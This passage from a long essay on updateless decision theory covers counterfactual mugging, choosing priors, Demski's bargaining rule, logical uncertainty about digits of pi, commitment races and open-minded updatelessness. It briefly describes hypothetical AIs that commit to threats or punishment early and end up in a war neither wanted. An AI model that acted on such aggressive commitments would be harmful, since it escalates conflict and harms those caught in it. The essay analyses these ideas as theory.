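Demski also has an imagined opponent raise the main objections. An agent that will one day drop its old prior has a reason, judging by that prior, to rewrite itself so that it never does. The alternative is a prior that excludes endless links between branches, and unless reality excludes them too, recommending such a prior amounts to recommending delusion. Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out lizard worlds. He defends the restricted prior by comparing it to an assumption in learning theory. An agent can't safely learn by exploring if one wrong step could ruin it permanently, so theorists often assume that there are no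 such traps, without believing this of the real world. He also suspects that a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many specific links at once, in which case the restriction might have no drawback.

He replied to the threat of self-rewriting that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves, and that one with a broad prior would probably do so out of ignorance. The first of the theorems he later published with Hsia and Rapoport weakens this reply, because it holds for any prior. Lizards who reward outward behaviour meet the theorem's fairness condition, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and refuses the mugger because of them would be content to go on refusing. An agent can therefore approve of its own policy even when its prior is bad.

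*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* leaves three questions open: when the classic updateless rule is compatible with Eventual Learning, whether anyone can specify a rich prior under which that rule satisfies Learning-UDT, and whether the resulting agent could learn to act optimally in a wide class of problems that includes counterfactual mugging. Demski credits Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, with some progress. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* develops a related idea, which is to measure how much an act influences other branches and allow only a limited budget for acting on that influence.

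A comment under Demski's essay proposes that agents be updateless about physics but learn about logic. The commenter believes a formal version would imply something like Eventual Learning, but leaves the proof to future work. The proof matters because which planet one lives on seems to be a physical fact, and an agent that never updated on it would still let the lizards' planet shape its policy. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to relax one of the strong assumptions in the self-modification theorems by replacing it with an error that averages out as the agent learns. If the result holds up, it makes self-trust easier to explain, but an agent that trusts itself can still have a prior that gives the lizards' planet heavy weight.

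### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another approach keeps the odd hypotheses but limits what the agent may sacrifice to them. It builds on the idea of a bargain between branches, which Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski. Under Nash bargaining, a standard solution from game theory, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal.

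Demski gives a toy example in which the mugger comes five times, always relying on the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. Each payment of $100 in the asked branch earns $10,000 in the reward branch.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth, asked branch | Final wealth, reward branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
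| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The product is largest when the agent pays twice, but this depends on Demski's assumption that each branch would have $0 without a deal. In the asked branch, an agent that refuses keeps its $500. Measured against that $500, every payment is a loss, and no bargain is possible because the asked branch would get nothing from the reward branch in return.

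A second predictor would create the larger bargain that Demski has in mind. Suppose it used the same coin with the branches swapped, asking for $100 where the first predictor gives its reward and rewarding payers where the first one asks. An agent that paid both would come out $9,900 ahead however the coin landed, but Nesov's agent faces only one predictor.

A year later, Demski turned the idea into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT*. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. The fallback policy *b* is whatever an updateful agent would do. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than *b*, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes the product, over all the hypotheses, of

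E[U | π, Hᵢ] − E[U | *b*, Hᵢ].

The chosen policy also maximizes ordinary expected utility under some prior, though usually not the one the agent started with. Demski calls the starting prior "honest" and the one the bargain produces "fair".

Whether this rule allows paying the mugger depends on how the designer divides the prior. If the asked branch and the reward branch are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the asked branch $100 worse off than the fallback, so the rule forbids it. If both belong to a single hypothesis about life on Earth, that hypothesis gains $450 from paying, so the rule allows it. Dividing the prior more finely therefore makes the agent more updateful, and the designer still has to decide where to divide it.

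The rule gives an awkward result when the two hypotheses are Earth and Lizard World. The fallback is updateful, so it already earns the lizards' reward. Paying the mugger would forfeit *R* on Lizard World, so the rule forbids payment even if *e* is one in a trillion, unless the agent can make up the loss there in some other way. Demski had hoped in his earlier essay that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring the lizards as too greedy, but with this fallback it gives them a veto over payment.

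Demski also points out that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite utility functions, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains can't rise above zero. The rule then doesn't favor a policy over the fallback even if the policy benefits every other hypothesis. In a very broad set of hypotheses, every utility function may have its exact opposite, in which case no policy can improve on the fallback for all of them. He suggests requiring agreement only within a coalition that very probably includes human values.

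### Two candidate priors

To isolate the choice of prior, Demski imagines designers who have discovered the correct human utility function and know how to build an updateless AI that uses it. They still have to give the AI a prior. His imagined opponent says they should use exactly our own. With a broader prior, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, while a prior that already included too much information would make it turn down trades we would endorse.

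But the designers don't know exactly what the human prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, A and B, and can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. Suppose also that, judged from A, the result would be catastrophic if the AI stayed updateless with an even mixture of the two. Demski's opponent agrees that the designers would then want the AI to learn which prior is correct and act on that one.

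Suppose A gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million and B gives it one half, and the reward there is $1 million for an AI that would refuse the mugger on Earth whatever it discovered about human beliefs. An even mixture of A and B puts *e* at about 0.25, so refusing is worth about $250,000 and paying about $338. The AI therefore refuses, and it still refuses after learning that humans hold A, even though under A refusing is worth $1 and paying about $450.

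An updateless AI doesn't always get stuck like this, since it can adopt a policy of acting on whatever it finds out. *Geometric UDT* shows when this works, using an example where the AI is uncertain about human values. Humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the AI can tell which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

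| Policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to learn what humans value and provide it. In the second, people who value puppies also want puppies to exist in the world where humans turned out to value rainbows, and people who value rainbows want rainbows in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Because rainbows are easier to make, the AI makes them in both worlds, even after it has found out that humans value puppies. Demski thinks human values may really be like this, though one could give such hypotheses a probability of zero.

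The bargaining rule avoids the disaster. The fallback is to make what humans value, which scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would score 0 and 200, so the rule rejects it, even though its expected value is 5 higher. A reader objects that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the puppies or rainbows are in, rainbows are simply easier to make. Demski agrees, provided that an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what we want. He says that if the split instead expresses our uncertainty about our true values, we should prefer a policy that we know does better by those values, whatever they are. The bargaining policy meets that standard when compared with an updateful AI, because it can never do worse than one. But people who truly value rainbows in both worlds would get 200 from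 making rainbows everywhere and only 100 from the bargaining policy.

He believes uncertainty about the right prior can be treated the same way. The AI would then need some account of what makes one prior right and the other wrong.

### Accuracy and the authority of one's own prior

Judging priors by their accuracy about the actual world favours one that already includes how the coin landed. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a prior that gave the asked branch a probability of one half scores ln ½, or about −0.69, while a prior that gave it a probability of 1 gets the best possible score of 0. An agent with the second prior calculates that a policy of paying loses $100, so it refuses. If HCH's members picked the AI's prior for its accuracy alone, they would put everything they knew into it, and the AI could be updateless only about what it learned later. Anyone who thinks the prior should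 give one half to a coin that has already landed must be relying on a standard other than accuracy.

Demski reaches the same conclusion. He notes that if probabilities only describe uncertainty, no coin is really fair, because each one lands one way or the other. His partial standard, given in a footnote, is to regard a toss as fair if he can naturally interpret it as part of a sequence whose results seem to settle close to half and half, with no other pattern that he could exploit with his limited intelligence. People could check this against a record of tosses, though they would have to judge which sequence the toss naturally belongs to. There is no comparable record for Lizard World, because nobody has counted how often agents turn up on one planet or another.

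A subjectivist about probability denies that any such standard is needed. On this view, an agent's prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give, so the agent has no choice but to trust that prior. Demski's opponent supports this with a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Roughly, an agent that rates possible beliefs by how well they would guide the decisions it expects to face will rate its own highest.

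Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives that the agent can write down in full. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and knows that Bob has seen a forecast that will have moved him to either 90% or 10%. She expects his squared error to be 0.09 and her own to be 0.25, so she trusts his beliefs over hers without knowing what they are. Formally, her probability for an event *X*, given that Bob's probability for it is *y*, is also *y*:

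P_Alice(*X* | P_Bob(*X*) = *y*) = *y*.

The subjectivist can accept this and say that Alice will adopt Bob's figure once she hears it, by ordinary conditioning, without changing her prior. Demski replies that to plan for everything Bob might believe, Alice's prior must represent all his possible states of belief, which may be impossible if Bob's beliefs are as extensive as hers. Demski's opponent takes this to mean that updatelessness is still the ideal and that limited agents can only approximate it.

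The case of the two candidate priors is meant to block that conclusion. The opponent wanted the AI to be updateful about which prior was the human one. But humans don't know exactly what their prior is, so by the same reasoning they shouldn't commit to their present best guess. Demski refines this by saying that we seem more uncertain about which beliefs we endorse than about which we have. On the resulting view, the right prior depends on us, but we can still be mistaken about it. He compares this to a form of moral realism he calls "subjectively objective".

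This is a good argument against locking in the first prior that somebody writes down. It is less convincing as an argument that one correct prior exists, since two people could reflect carefully and one could endorse A while the other endorses B. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* expresses a similar doubt about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what agents should infer from their own existence and position in the world. Updateless theory treats rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and the post raises the questions of whether that is correct and where the preferences are supposed to come from. If priors are also partly a matter of preference, an AI that studies people to find the right prior is learning what they care about, and the answer may differ from person to person.

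The people inside HCH would first have to decide which prior to use, and none of them can remember holding one from before they learned that they lived on Earth. They could choose a prior by its results, rejecting any that made the AI obey lizards and keeping one that made it pay the mugger. But that prior would then be no evidence that the AI should pay, because they would have chosen it for that result.

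## How thinking itself changes the decision

In a sequel to his original post, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which an agent can work out by thinking, unlike the result of a coin toss. This version is called logical counterfactual mugging. If the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives a reward (here $1,000) to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the money.

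The reward branch is now impossible in a stronger sense. A coin could have landed the other way if someone had tossed it a little harder, but nobody could have made the 10,000th digit of pi odd, because its value follows from the definition of pi. A world where it is odd contains a contradiction, as does a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

Even so, an agent that hasn't computed the digit can sensibly give both answers equal probability. It has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, uses the example of a much more distant digit, the 10^1,000,000th digit of pi. A good reasoner with no quick way to compute that digit should give a probability of roughly 10% to its being a 7, because the digits look random to anyone who lacks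 the resources to compute them. Five of the ten possible digits are even, so the same reasoning gives an even digit a probability of one half.

To an agent in this position, a policy of paying is worth $450, as it would be with a coin. That value falls as the agent calculates.

| What the agent has done | Probability that the digit is even | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | +$450 |
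| Run a rough check that is right 90% of the time, which gave "even" | 0.9 | +$10 |
| Run a better check that is right 95% of the time, which gave "even" | 0.95 | −$45 |
| Computed the digit | 1 | −$100 |

Calculating the digit of pi has the same effect as seeing how the coin landed. An agent could think about its policy for the coin toss as long as it liked and still judge it as it would have before the toss, but careful thought about the digit can remove the uncertainty that made paying look worthwhile. An agent that deliberates longer may therefore reach a different answer without having found a mistake in its earlier reasoning.

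### What the predictor has to work out

The new version has a difficulty that the coin version didn't. If the digit is odd, the predictor must work out what the agent would do after finding that it is even. A reader commenting on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, objects that this question has no answer, since an agent that checked the digit would find that it was odd.

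Nesov proposes that the predictor edit the agent's program. It finds the step that computes the digit, replaces the result with "even", and sees whether the edited program pays. This is easy if one clearly marked step computes the digit, but in a mind where the same knowledge appears in many places, the outcome may depend on which of them the predictor edits. Another suggestion from the comments is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the proof from "the digit is even" to "the agent pays" is much shorter than the proof to "the agent refuses", the predictor treats the agent as one that pays. This works best when the digit is much harder to compute than the agent's behaviour is to analyse.

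The predictor could also tell a simulated agent that the digit is even and watch what it does. But an agent that can check the digit would do very well without being updateless. When told that an odd digit is even, it would realize it was in a simulation and agree to pay, which earns the real agent the reward. When the digit really was even, it would refuse and keep its $100. So the predictor has to tamper with the simulated agent's calculation too, or deal only with agents that can't check.

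### Building an agent that will know the digit

The commitment argument still applies to digits. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't compute the digit and has to write a program that can. The program will face the mugger, and the AI will receive whatever the program earns. Deciding whether the program pays amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi should accept, so it should write a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

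*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report on work from 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, describes the same conflict. An agent too weak to compute the digit should pay, and an agent that finds the digit obvious should refuse. Yet the weak agent would build a strong agent that pays.

This is harder to defend by saying that the agent cares about the other branch. Someone can care about how their life would have gone if a coin had landed differently, but it isn't clear what they would care about in a branch that contradicts arithmetic. A commenter on the 2012 post calls this a type error, because agents care about things, and a false mathematical statement doesn't describe anything. A designer who hasn't computed the digit is in the same position as one who builds an AI before the coin lands, so they avoid this problem, but only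 for digits they don't yet know.

An AI that pays the mugger can still do arithmetic when it is useful. Suppose it is offered $100 for saying correctly whether the digit is even. Guessing earns $50 on average and computing the digit first earns $100, so it should compute. The workshop participants wanted an algorithm that would do this and still pay the mugger. Their solution, developed partly by Paul Christiano, chooses which program to run next instead of which answer to give. It can choose "compute the digit, then answer" for the bet and "pay whatever the digit is" for the mugger. To evaluate these programs, it gives weight to several mathematical theories, including some that are inconsistent because they contain a false claim about a digit. Somebody still has to choose the weights, so the problem of choosing a prior now extends to mathematics.

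### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, thinks the digit illustrates a general trade-off. An agent that learns a fact and acts on it does better wherever the fact is useful. But it loses the benefits of following one policy across all the ways the fact could have turned out, such as the mugger's reward. The same conflict can arise over the trillionth digit of pi, the tenth digit, or whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

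An agent that knew exactly when it would need each fact could have both benefits. If it expected to need the trillionth digit only on a quiz show, it could plan to compute it there, answer the question and then forget the digit. Soto argues that agents rarely know this. They don't know which situations they will face, how a fact will help, or even which facts they could learn.

Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the trade-off. An agent might compute the digit, find that it is even, and then ask whether to set this fact aside. If it decides using everything it knows, it won't, because setting the fact aside would lose $100 and gain nothing. If it decides by a rule that ignores the digit, it is being updateless about the digit, and it needed a reason to adopt that rule before the digit could influence it. Soto makes the same objection to proposals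 to seal off dangerous information in a separate part of the mind, because something still has to decide what to seal off.

The agent can choose a policy early and learn afterwards. Abram Demski's 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that thinks briefly, selects a policy, and then thinks for longer and feeds the results into that policy. Suppose it selects a policy after one second and acts after a day. If the digit takes an hour to compute, the agent chooses to pay while both answers still look equally likely, and it pays the next day even though it knows the digit by then. If the digit takes a tenth of a second, the agent already knows it when choosing a policy, so it refuses to pay.

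An agent that chose earlier would pay on easier digits too, but it would also depend on cruder beliefs and, in Demski's words, have to accept "crazier possibilities". He calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on how long to think before choosing. Eventual Learning, his later proposal for making updateless agents learn, leaves a similar gap. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which draws on a discussion with him, reports growing doubt that anything more complete than this partial version can be achieved.

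Updatelessness is easier about coins than about mathematics. The agent that chooses a policy for a coin flip can reason as well as the one that carries it out, so it can decide in advance what to do for each outcome. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that an agent learning mathematics becomes a better reasoner over time. Its early self can't list every proof it might find and decide how to respond to each, so it has to write a program for a later self whose reasoning it doesn't yet understand. Humans face a similar problem when they build an AI more capable than they are.

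### A race to commit

The trade-off may matter more between agents than with the mugger, because agents can also learn about each other by thinking. The game of Chicken shows what can go wrong. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first figure in each cell is Ann's payoff.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | $0, $0 | −$100, +$100 |
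| Ann goes straight | +$100, −$100 | −$1,000, −$1,000 |

Ann could study Ben first and then choose her best response to what he will do. But if Ben foresees this, he can commit to going straight, and Ann's best response is to swerve and lose $100. She might do better by committing before she thinks about him at all.

Suppose that a driver who hasn't committed swerves after learning that the other has, and that both agree to swerve if neither has committed. Let *h* be Ann's probability that Ben has committed. If she commits, she expects (1 − *h*) × $100 − *h* × $1,000. If she waits, she expects −*h* × $100. Committing is better whenever *h* is below 0.1. If *h* is 0.05, for example, she expects $45 from committing and −$5 from waiting.

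Ben can reason in the same way. If both start with *h* at 0.05, both commit, and each loses $1,000. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything. With a little more thought, Ann might have realized that Ben was in the same position and therefore likely to commit. But she might also have realized that he had already committed, in which case she would have swerved. Soto notes that even general reflection on the incentives in a game is a rough way of predicting the other player, so an agent can have a reason to stop thinking very early.

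Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, names this situation and discusses it for agents that choose only by expected consequences, without regard to how a threat came about. Such agents will bully anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. An agent comes first in the race if it commits before learning of the other side's commitment, regardless of which side commits earlier by the clock. Demski describes the contest between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In his 2019 post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he links this trouble to logical uncertainty and says he had come to see updateless decision theory as "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail".

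Even commitments that aren't aggressive can end badly. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two hypothetical AIs that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. They adopt slightly different definitions of a fair bargain, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

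The post argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because the race rewards them for committing before they are wise enough to see it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) takes the opposite view, although it accepts that two sides could each make a severe threat before looking at what the other had done. Soto isn't convinced that greater intelligence is enough. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, because better reasoners also find better ways to take advantage of each other.

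The table supports a more moderate conclusion than either side's. Ann and Ben crash only because both start with *h* below 0.1. If they had started at 0.2, both would have waited. Whether real agents would race therefore depends on what they believe before they have thought much, and Soto says it is unclear how common the dangerous beliefs are.

This uncertainty also makes it risky to leave advanced AIs to work out how updateless to be. Soto does not think it very likely (above 80%) that most superintelligences will converge on one neatly specified level of updatelessness, that this level will be high, or that they will easily avoid commitment races. He would even call this unlikely (below 50%). These are his judgments, not the output of a model. He adds that strong updateless commitments, as currently understood, would probably be bad because they make bargaining harder.

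### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A reader of Soto's essay proposed that an agent should act on everything it works out by calculation but remain updateless about what it observes.

The reader gave two advantages of such an agent. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should end reasonably, and it can still cooperate in the predictor cases likely to arise in practice. However, it does badly in logical counterfactual mugging, which the reader thinks will be rare. An agent that saw such a case coming could commit in advance, for instance by building another agent that pays.

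Soto's first objection is that calculation and observation aren't sharply distinct. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on how the world is. The reader replied that a designer can draw the boundary around the agent, so that whatever comes in through its sensors is observation and whatever it computes internally is calculation. Another reader suggested separating the two by subject. Enough computing power would reveal the only consistent answer to a mathematical question, but no amount would reveal how an unseen coin landed.

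Both replies draw a usable line, but in different places. Suppose the agent reads the 10,000th digit of pi in a printed table. Under the first reply, this is an observation, so the agent pays the mugger, although it would have refused if it had computed the digit itself. Under the second reply, the agent refuses in either case, but it must sort its observations into mathematical and empirical ones, and some are mixed. One commenter on the 2012 post imagines a safe that contains an empirical fact and opens with a combination found by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents then feels much like not knowing the solution. Soto allows that the boundary may be clear enough in practice, and he grants it for the sake of argument.

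His second objection is that other agents may not accept the same limit. If every agent acted on its calculations, each could safely do so. But an agent that commits before calculating can exploit those that don't, and nothing guarantees that all superintelligences will give up this advantage. The reader asked why it should matter if a few agents are updateless about logic, and wanted a realistic bargaining case where being one of them helps.

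Chicken is such a case, at least on paper. If Ann always thinks first and responds to what she works out, she never crashes and loses at most $100, which is better than risking $1,000. But once others know how she decides, more of them will commit to driving straight, and ten such encounters cost her as much as one crash. A designer who worried mainly about disasters could reasonably accept those losses.

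Letting the agent commit in advance is more troubling for the proposal. If the agent may bind itself before computing a digit, it may also bind itself before thinking about Ben, and then the race begins again. Soto makes the related point that an agent has to choose such a commitment before it has thought much about anything, so it may choose badly. To keep the first advantage, the designer would have to forbid early commitments and also accept the losses from logical muggings.

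### Whether an updateless agent ever needs to avoid information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped develop functional decision theory, objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared of information. On his view, an updateless agent learns freely and reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Learning the fact doesn't break its coordination with its counterparts in other branches, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless another agent would punish it just for knowing something. He thinks an agent that punishes it for this should lose by doing so.

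Soto agreed that "scared" was a caricature, but replied that the agent still has to decide how much its actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets the agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. No rule determines the right amount for every agent regardless of its beliefs, so agents with different priors will choose different policies, and those policies may conflict.

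Yudkowsky is right about an agent that has already worked out its whole policy. Once Ann has committed, nothing she learns about Ben changes what she does. But this doesn't help her choose the policy. To judge whether to commit, she has to estimate what Ben will do, and the better her estimate, the closer she comes to responding to him instead of making him respond to her. If Ben is as updateless as Ann and chose his policy from an equally hopeful prior, they both go straight, even though he gains nothing by threatening a driver who is known to ignore threats.

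### What a person can still judge from before thinking

People who consider these questions have already done a great deal of thinking. Most readers have never computed the trillionth digit of pi, so they can easily give it equal chances of being odd or even. But suppose the mugger uses the first decimal digit and asks for $100 because that digit, 1, is odd. Someone who has known since school that pi begins 3.14 can't recall what they would have expected before they learned it.

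People could treat the digit as typical and give a probability of one half that it is even, but this method has no clear limit. A commenter on Nesov's sequel asks whether an agent that pays when the predictor uses the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi should also pay when it uses the parity of 10,000 itself, or of 0. About half of all whole numbers are odd, so treating 0 as a typical number also gives a probability of one half. Hardly anyone would pay $100 because 0 is even. The difference seems to be that people can imagine not knowing the digit but can't imagine not knowing whether 0 is even. That depends on the person, since a young child may know neither.

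A person also couldn't go back to a point before all thought, because the case for paying the mugger takes arithmetic to state. Somebody with no opinion on whether 2 + 2 = 4 couldn't work out that the policy was worth $450, or see why policies were worth comparing. Any verdict "from before thinking" therefore comes from some later stage, when the person understands the question but doesn't yet know the answer to the particular sum. Different stages can give different verdicts, and the person needs a reason to prefer one of them.

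When a policy depends on a fact nobody has worked out yet, a designer can judge it from what they know now. They can decide today that an AI should pay on the trillionth digit of pi, because both answers still seem possible to them. If the designer already knew the fact, they would have to imagine an earlier reasoner who didn't know it and explain why that reasoner should have authority. People inside HCH are in the same position, and every conclusion they reach adds another fact that they would have to treat this way.

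Choosing the present stage also has risks. Soto observes that humans don't seem to have lost any important advantage by learning what they have so far, but that we may still know very little of what matters in dealings between superintelligences. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from the moment he first learned of the idea, and some years later was glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. That is some evidence against committing early, since he had come to understand the dangers better. But it is also his later self's judgment, and a commitment to be updateless is meant to hold even when the later self would prefer to drop it.

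## Policies chosen before all the possibilities have been thought of

Someone who hasn't computed a digit of pi still knows that it is odd or even, and can give each answer a probability. A person who has never conceived of a possibility can't do even that. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a short book about this condition, describe a conservationist who wants to rid Australia of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may or may not eat it, and she weighs both outcomes. But it never occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants, so that outcome isn't in her calculation at all, even with a low probability. (In the 1920s a released moth did destroy the cactus, but some other introduced controls turned out badly.)

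On their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, a nineteenth-century physicist was unaware of special relativity, and a tenant who hasn't thought that her landlord might sell the flat is unaware of that possibility. Coming to conceive of such a possibility is called awareness growth. It is an expansion if the new possibility is inconsistent with everything the person had considered, as when the tenant thinks of the sale. It is a refinement if the person splits an old possibility into finer ones, as when the tenant starts to distinguish high interest rates from low ones.

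An updateful agent that has overlooked something can often recover, because it chooses again whenever it learns more. If the moth starts eating native plants, the conservationist can account for that in her next decision. An updateless agent keeps to a policy it picked by summing over the ways things could go, and a bounded deliberator can only sum over the ways it has thought of.

Omissions are also harder to notice when part of a policy's value lies in worlds that don't occur. Suppose nobody judging the mugger's offer has considered that the predictor might, in the reward branch, also impose a $2,000 fine on everyone it expects to pay. If it does, the policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × ($1,000 − $2,000) = −$550 instead of $450. An agent in the asked branch would never see the fine, so it might keep paying without discovering the mistake.

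### An opponent Alice hadn't thought of

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness state, the set of propositions it is aware of, grows. They worry that commitment races will push early AIs into binding themselves before those AIs have thought of enough possibilities. A closed-minded agent ignores this growth and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent uses its current views to work out what prior it should have had at the outset over everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among the policies consistent with what it has already done.

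Revising a prior in this way is different from updating on evidence. An open-minded agent would still pay Demski's mugger every week on the same coin, since it always knew that the coin could land either way. A closed-minded agent can't follow its plan if it discovers a rule that makes its next move impossible. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could then turn open-minded or follow the nearest workable policy.

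Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. Each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she chooses hers. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor makes the best response to her policy. It dares if it foresees that she would then swerve, and it swerves if it foresees that she would dare regardless. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is.

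Alice does best to dare if the predictor swerves, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what she does when it dares.

| Alice's response to a predictor who dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Value by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10 × P(crazy) |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice is aware of both types from the start, swerving is better when the probability of the crazy type is above 0.1. Macé and colleagues concede that a crazy predictor may be unlikely in this game. They think the same problem could arise more plausibly in bargaining, where the other side may have committed to an idea of fairness that the agent has never thought of.

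Now suppose that Alice has thought only of normal predictors. She adopts a policy of always daring and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, which her beliefs had ruled out, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy. (She might instead have thought, for example, that her senses were deceiving her.) A closed-minded Alice dares as planned, and if the predictor is crazy, she crashes.

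An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type. If she settles on one half, as she would by treating both types alike, daring was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 0.05, daring was worth −0.5, so she keeps to daring, even though she can work out that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. An updateful agent in her position would swerve.

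### Why Alice can't have both properties

Macé and colleagues want an open-minded agent to be unexploitable and to have an ex ante optimal policy, meaning the best policy by its revised prior. An agent is exploitable if some opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. In Alice's case, the two requirements conflict if P(crazy) is one half under her revised prior.

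1. Once she is aware of the crazy type, ex ante optimality requires her to swerve when the predictor dares, because swerving is worth −1 and daring −5.
2. A normal predictor foresees this. If it dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so it dares.
3. She now gets −1 against the normal predictor, where her old policy would have got her 0. She is exploitable.
4. To prevent this, she would have to go on daring even after thinking of the crazy type. But she can't tell the two types apart when a predictor dares, so she would also crash into the crazy ones. Her policy would be worth −5, which isn't optimal.

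The conflict disappears when P(crazy) is below 0.1, because always daring then meets both requirements.

Macé and colleagues define one rule for each property. Under ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, Alice follows the policy that is best by her revised prior and accepts that she will sometimes be exploited. Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness works the same way, except that she keeps to what was acceptable before if revising her policy would make her exploitable. When P(crazy) is one half, she dares under the unexploitable rule, as a closed-minded agent would. An agent following this rule still differs from a closed-minded one where nobody can take advantage, for instance when an agent playing alone discovers a better move.

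They prefer the optimal rule and think the other "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". That seems right for this example. If Alice had been aware of both types from the start and thought them equally likely, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared against her too. She accepts the loss of 1 to avoid crashes with crazy predictors, and open-mindedness does not increase that loss. In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply is that Alice gives up no expected value under the prior she thinks she should have had, and that by committing this way she defers to her more aware self.

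### Opponents who choose what to reveal

That defence is weaker when an opponent decides which possibilities Alice thinks of. Suppose there are nine kinds of predictor besides the normal and crazy types, and all nine would swerve if they foresaw that Alice would dare. If she thought of all eleven types and gave them equal probability, P(crazy) would be 1/11 and daring would be worth about −0.91, slightly better than swerving. But if an opponent draws her attention only to the crazy type, she sets P(crazy) at 1/2 and swerves. Everything she has learned is true and relevant, and she has applied her own principle correctly, but she ends up with a policy she would reject if she had thought of the other nine types.

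An opponent could also present Alice with a new possibility by committing to a strange strategy that she has never considered. If she then decides that she should have given such strategies a substantial probability, she may accommodate the opponent. Other agents would then have a reason to adopt strange commitments early, which would restart the race that open-mindedness was meant to make less dangerous. The strength of that incentive depends on how much weight she gives to strategies that agents adopt to influence her.

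An updateful Alice could ask why this opponent brought up crazy predictors and treat the answer as evidence. An open-minded Alice doesn't revise her prior on such evidence, so her policy would have to specify in advance how to treat ideas from someone with a stake in her response. The unexploitable rule is a crude version of such a policy, since it rules out any revision that would benefit an opponent.

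The economics paper *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes an auction in which suppliers bidding for a project can point out considerations that the buyer and the other bidders haven't thought of. If a single bidder is first to make everyone aware of everything the participants have thought of between them, that bidder may be paid for it, even without winning the contract. With several rival bidders, one may reveal what another would rather hide. Alice faces a single predictor and doesn't set the rules, so she has no such protection.

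### Arguments that work for evidence but not for new ideas

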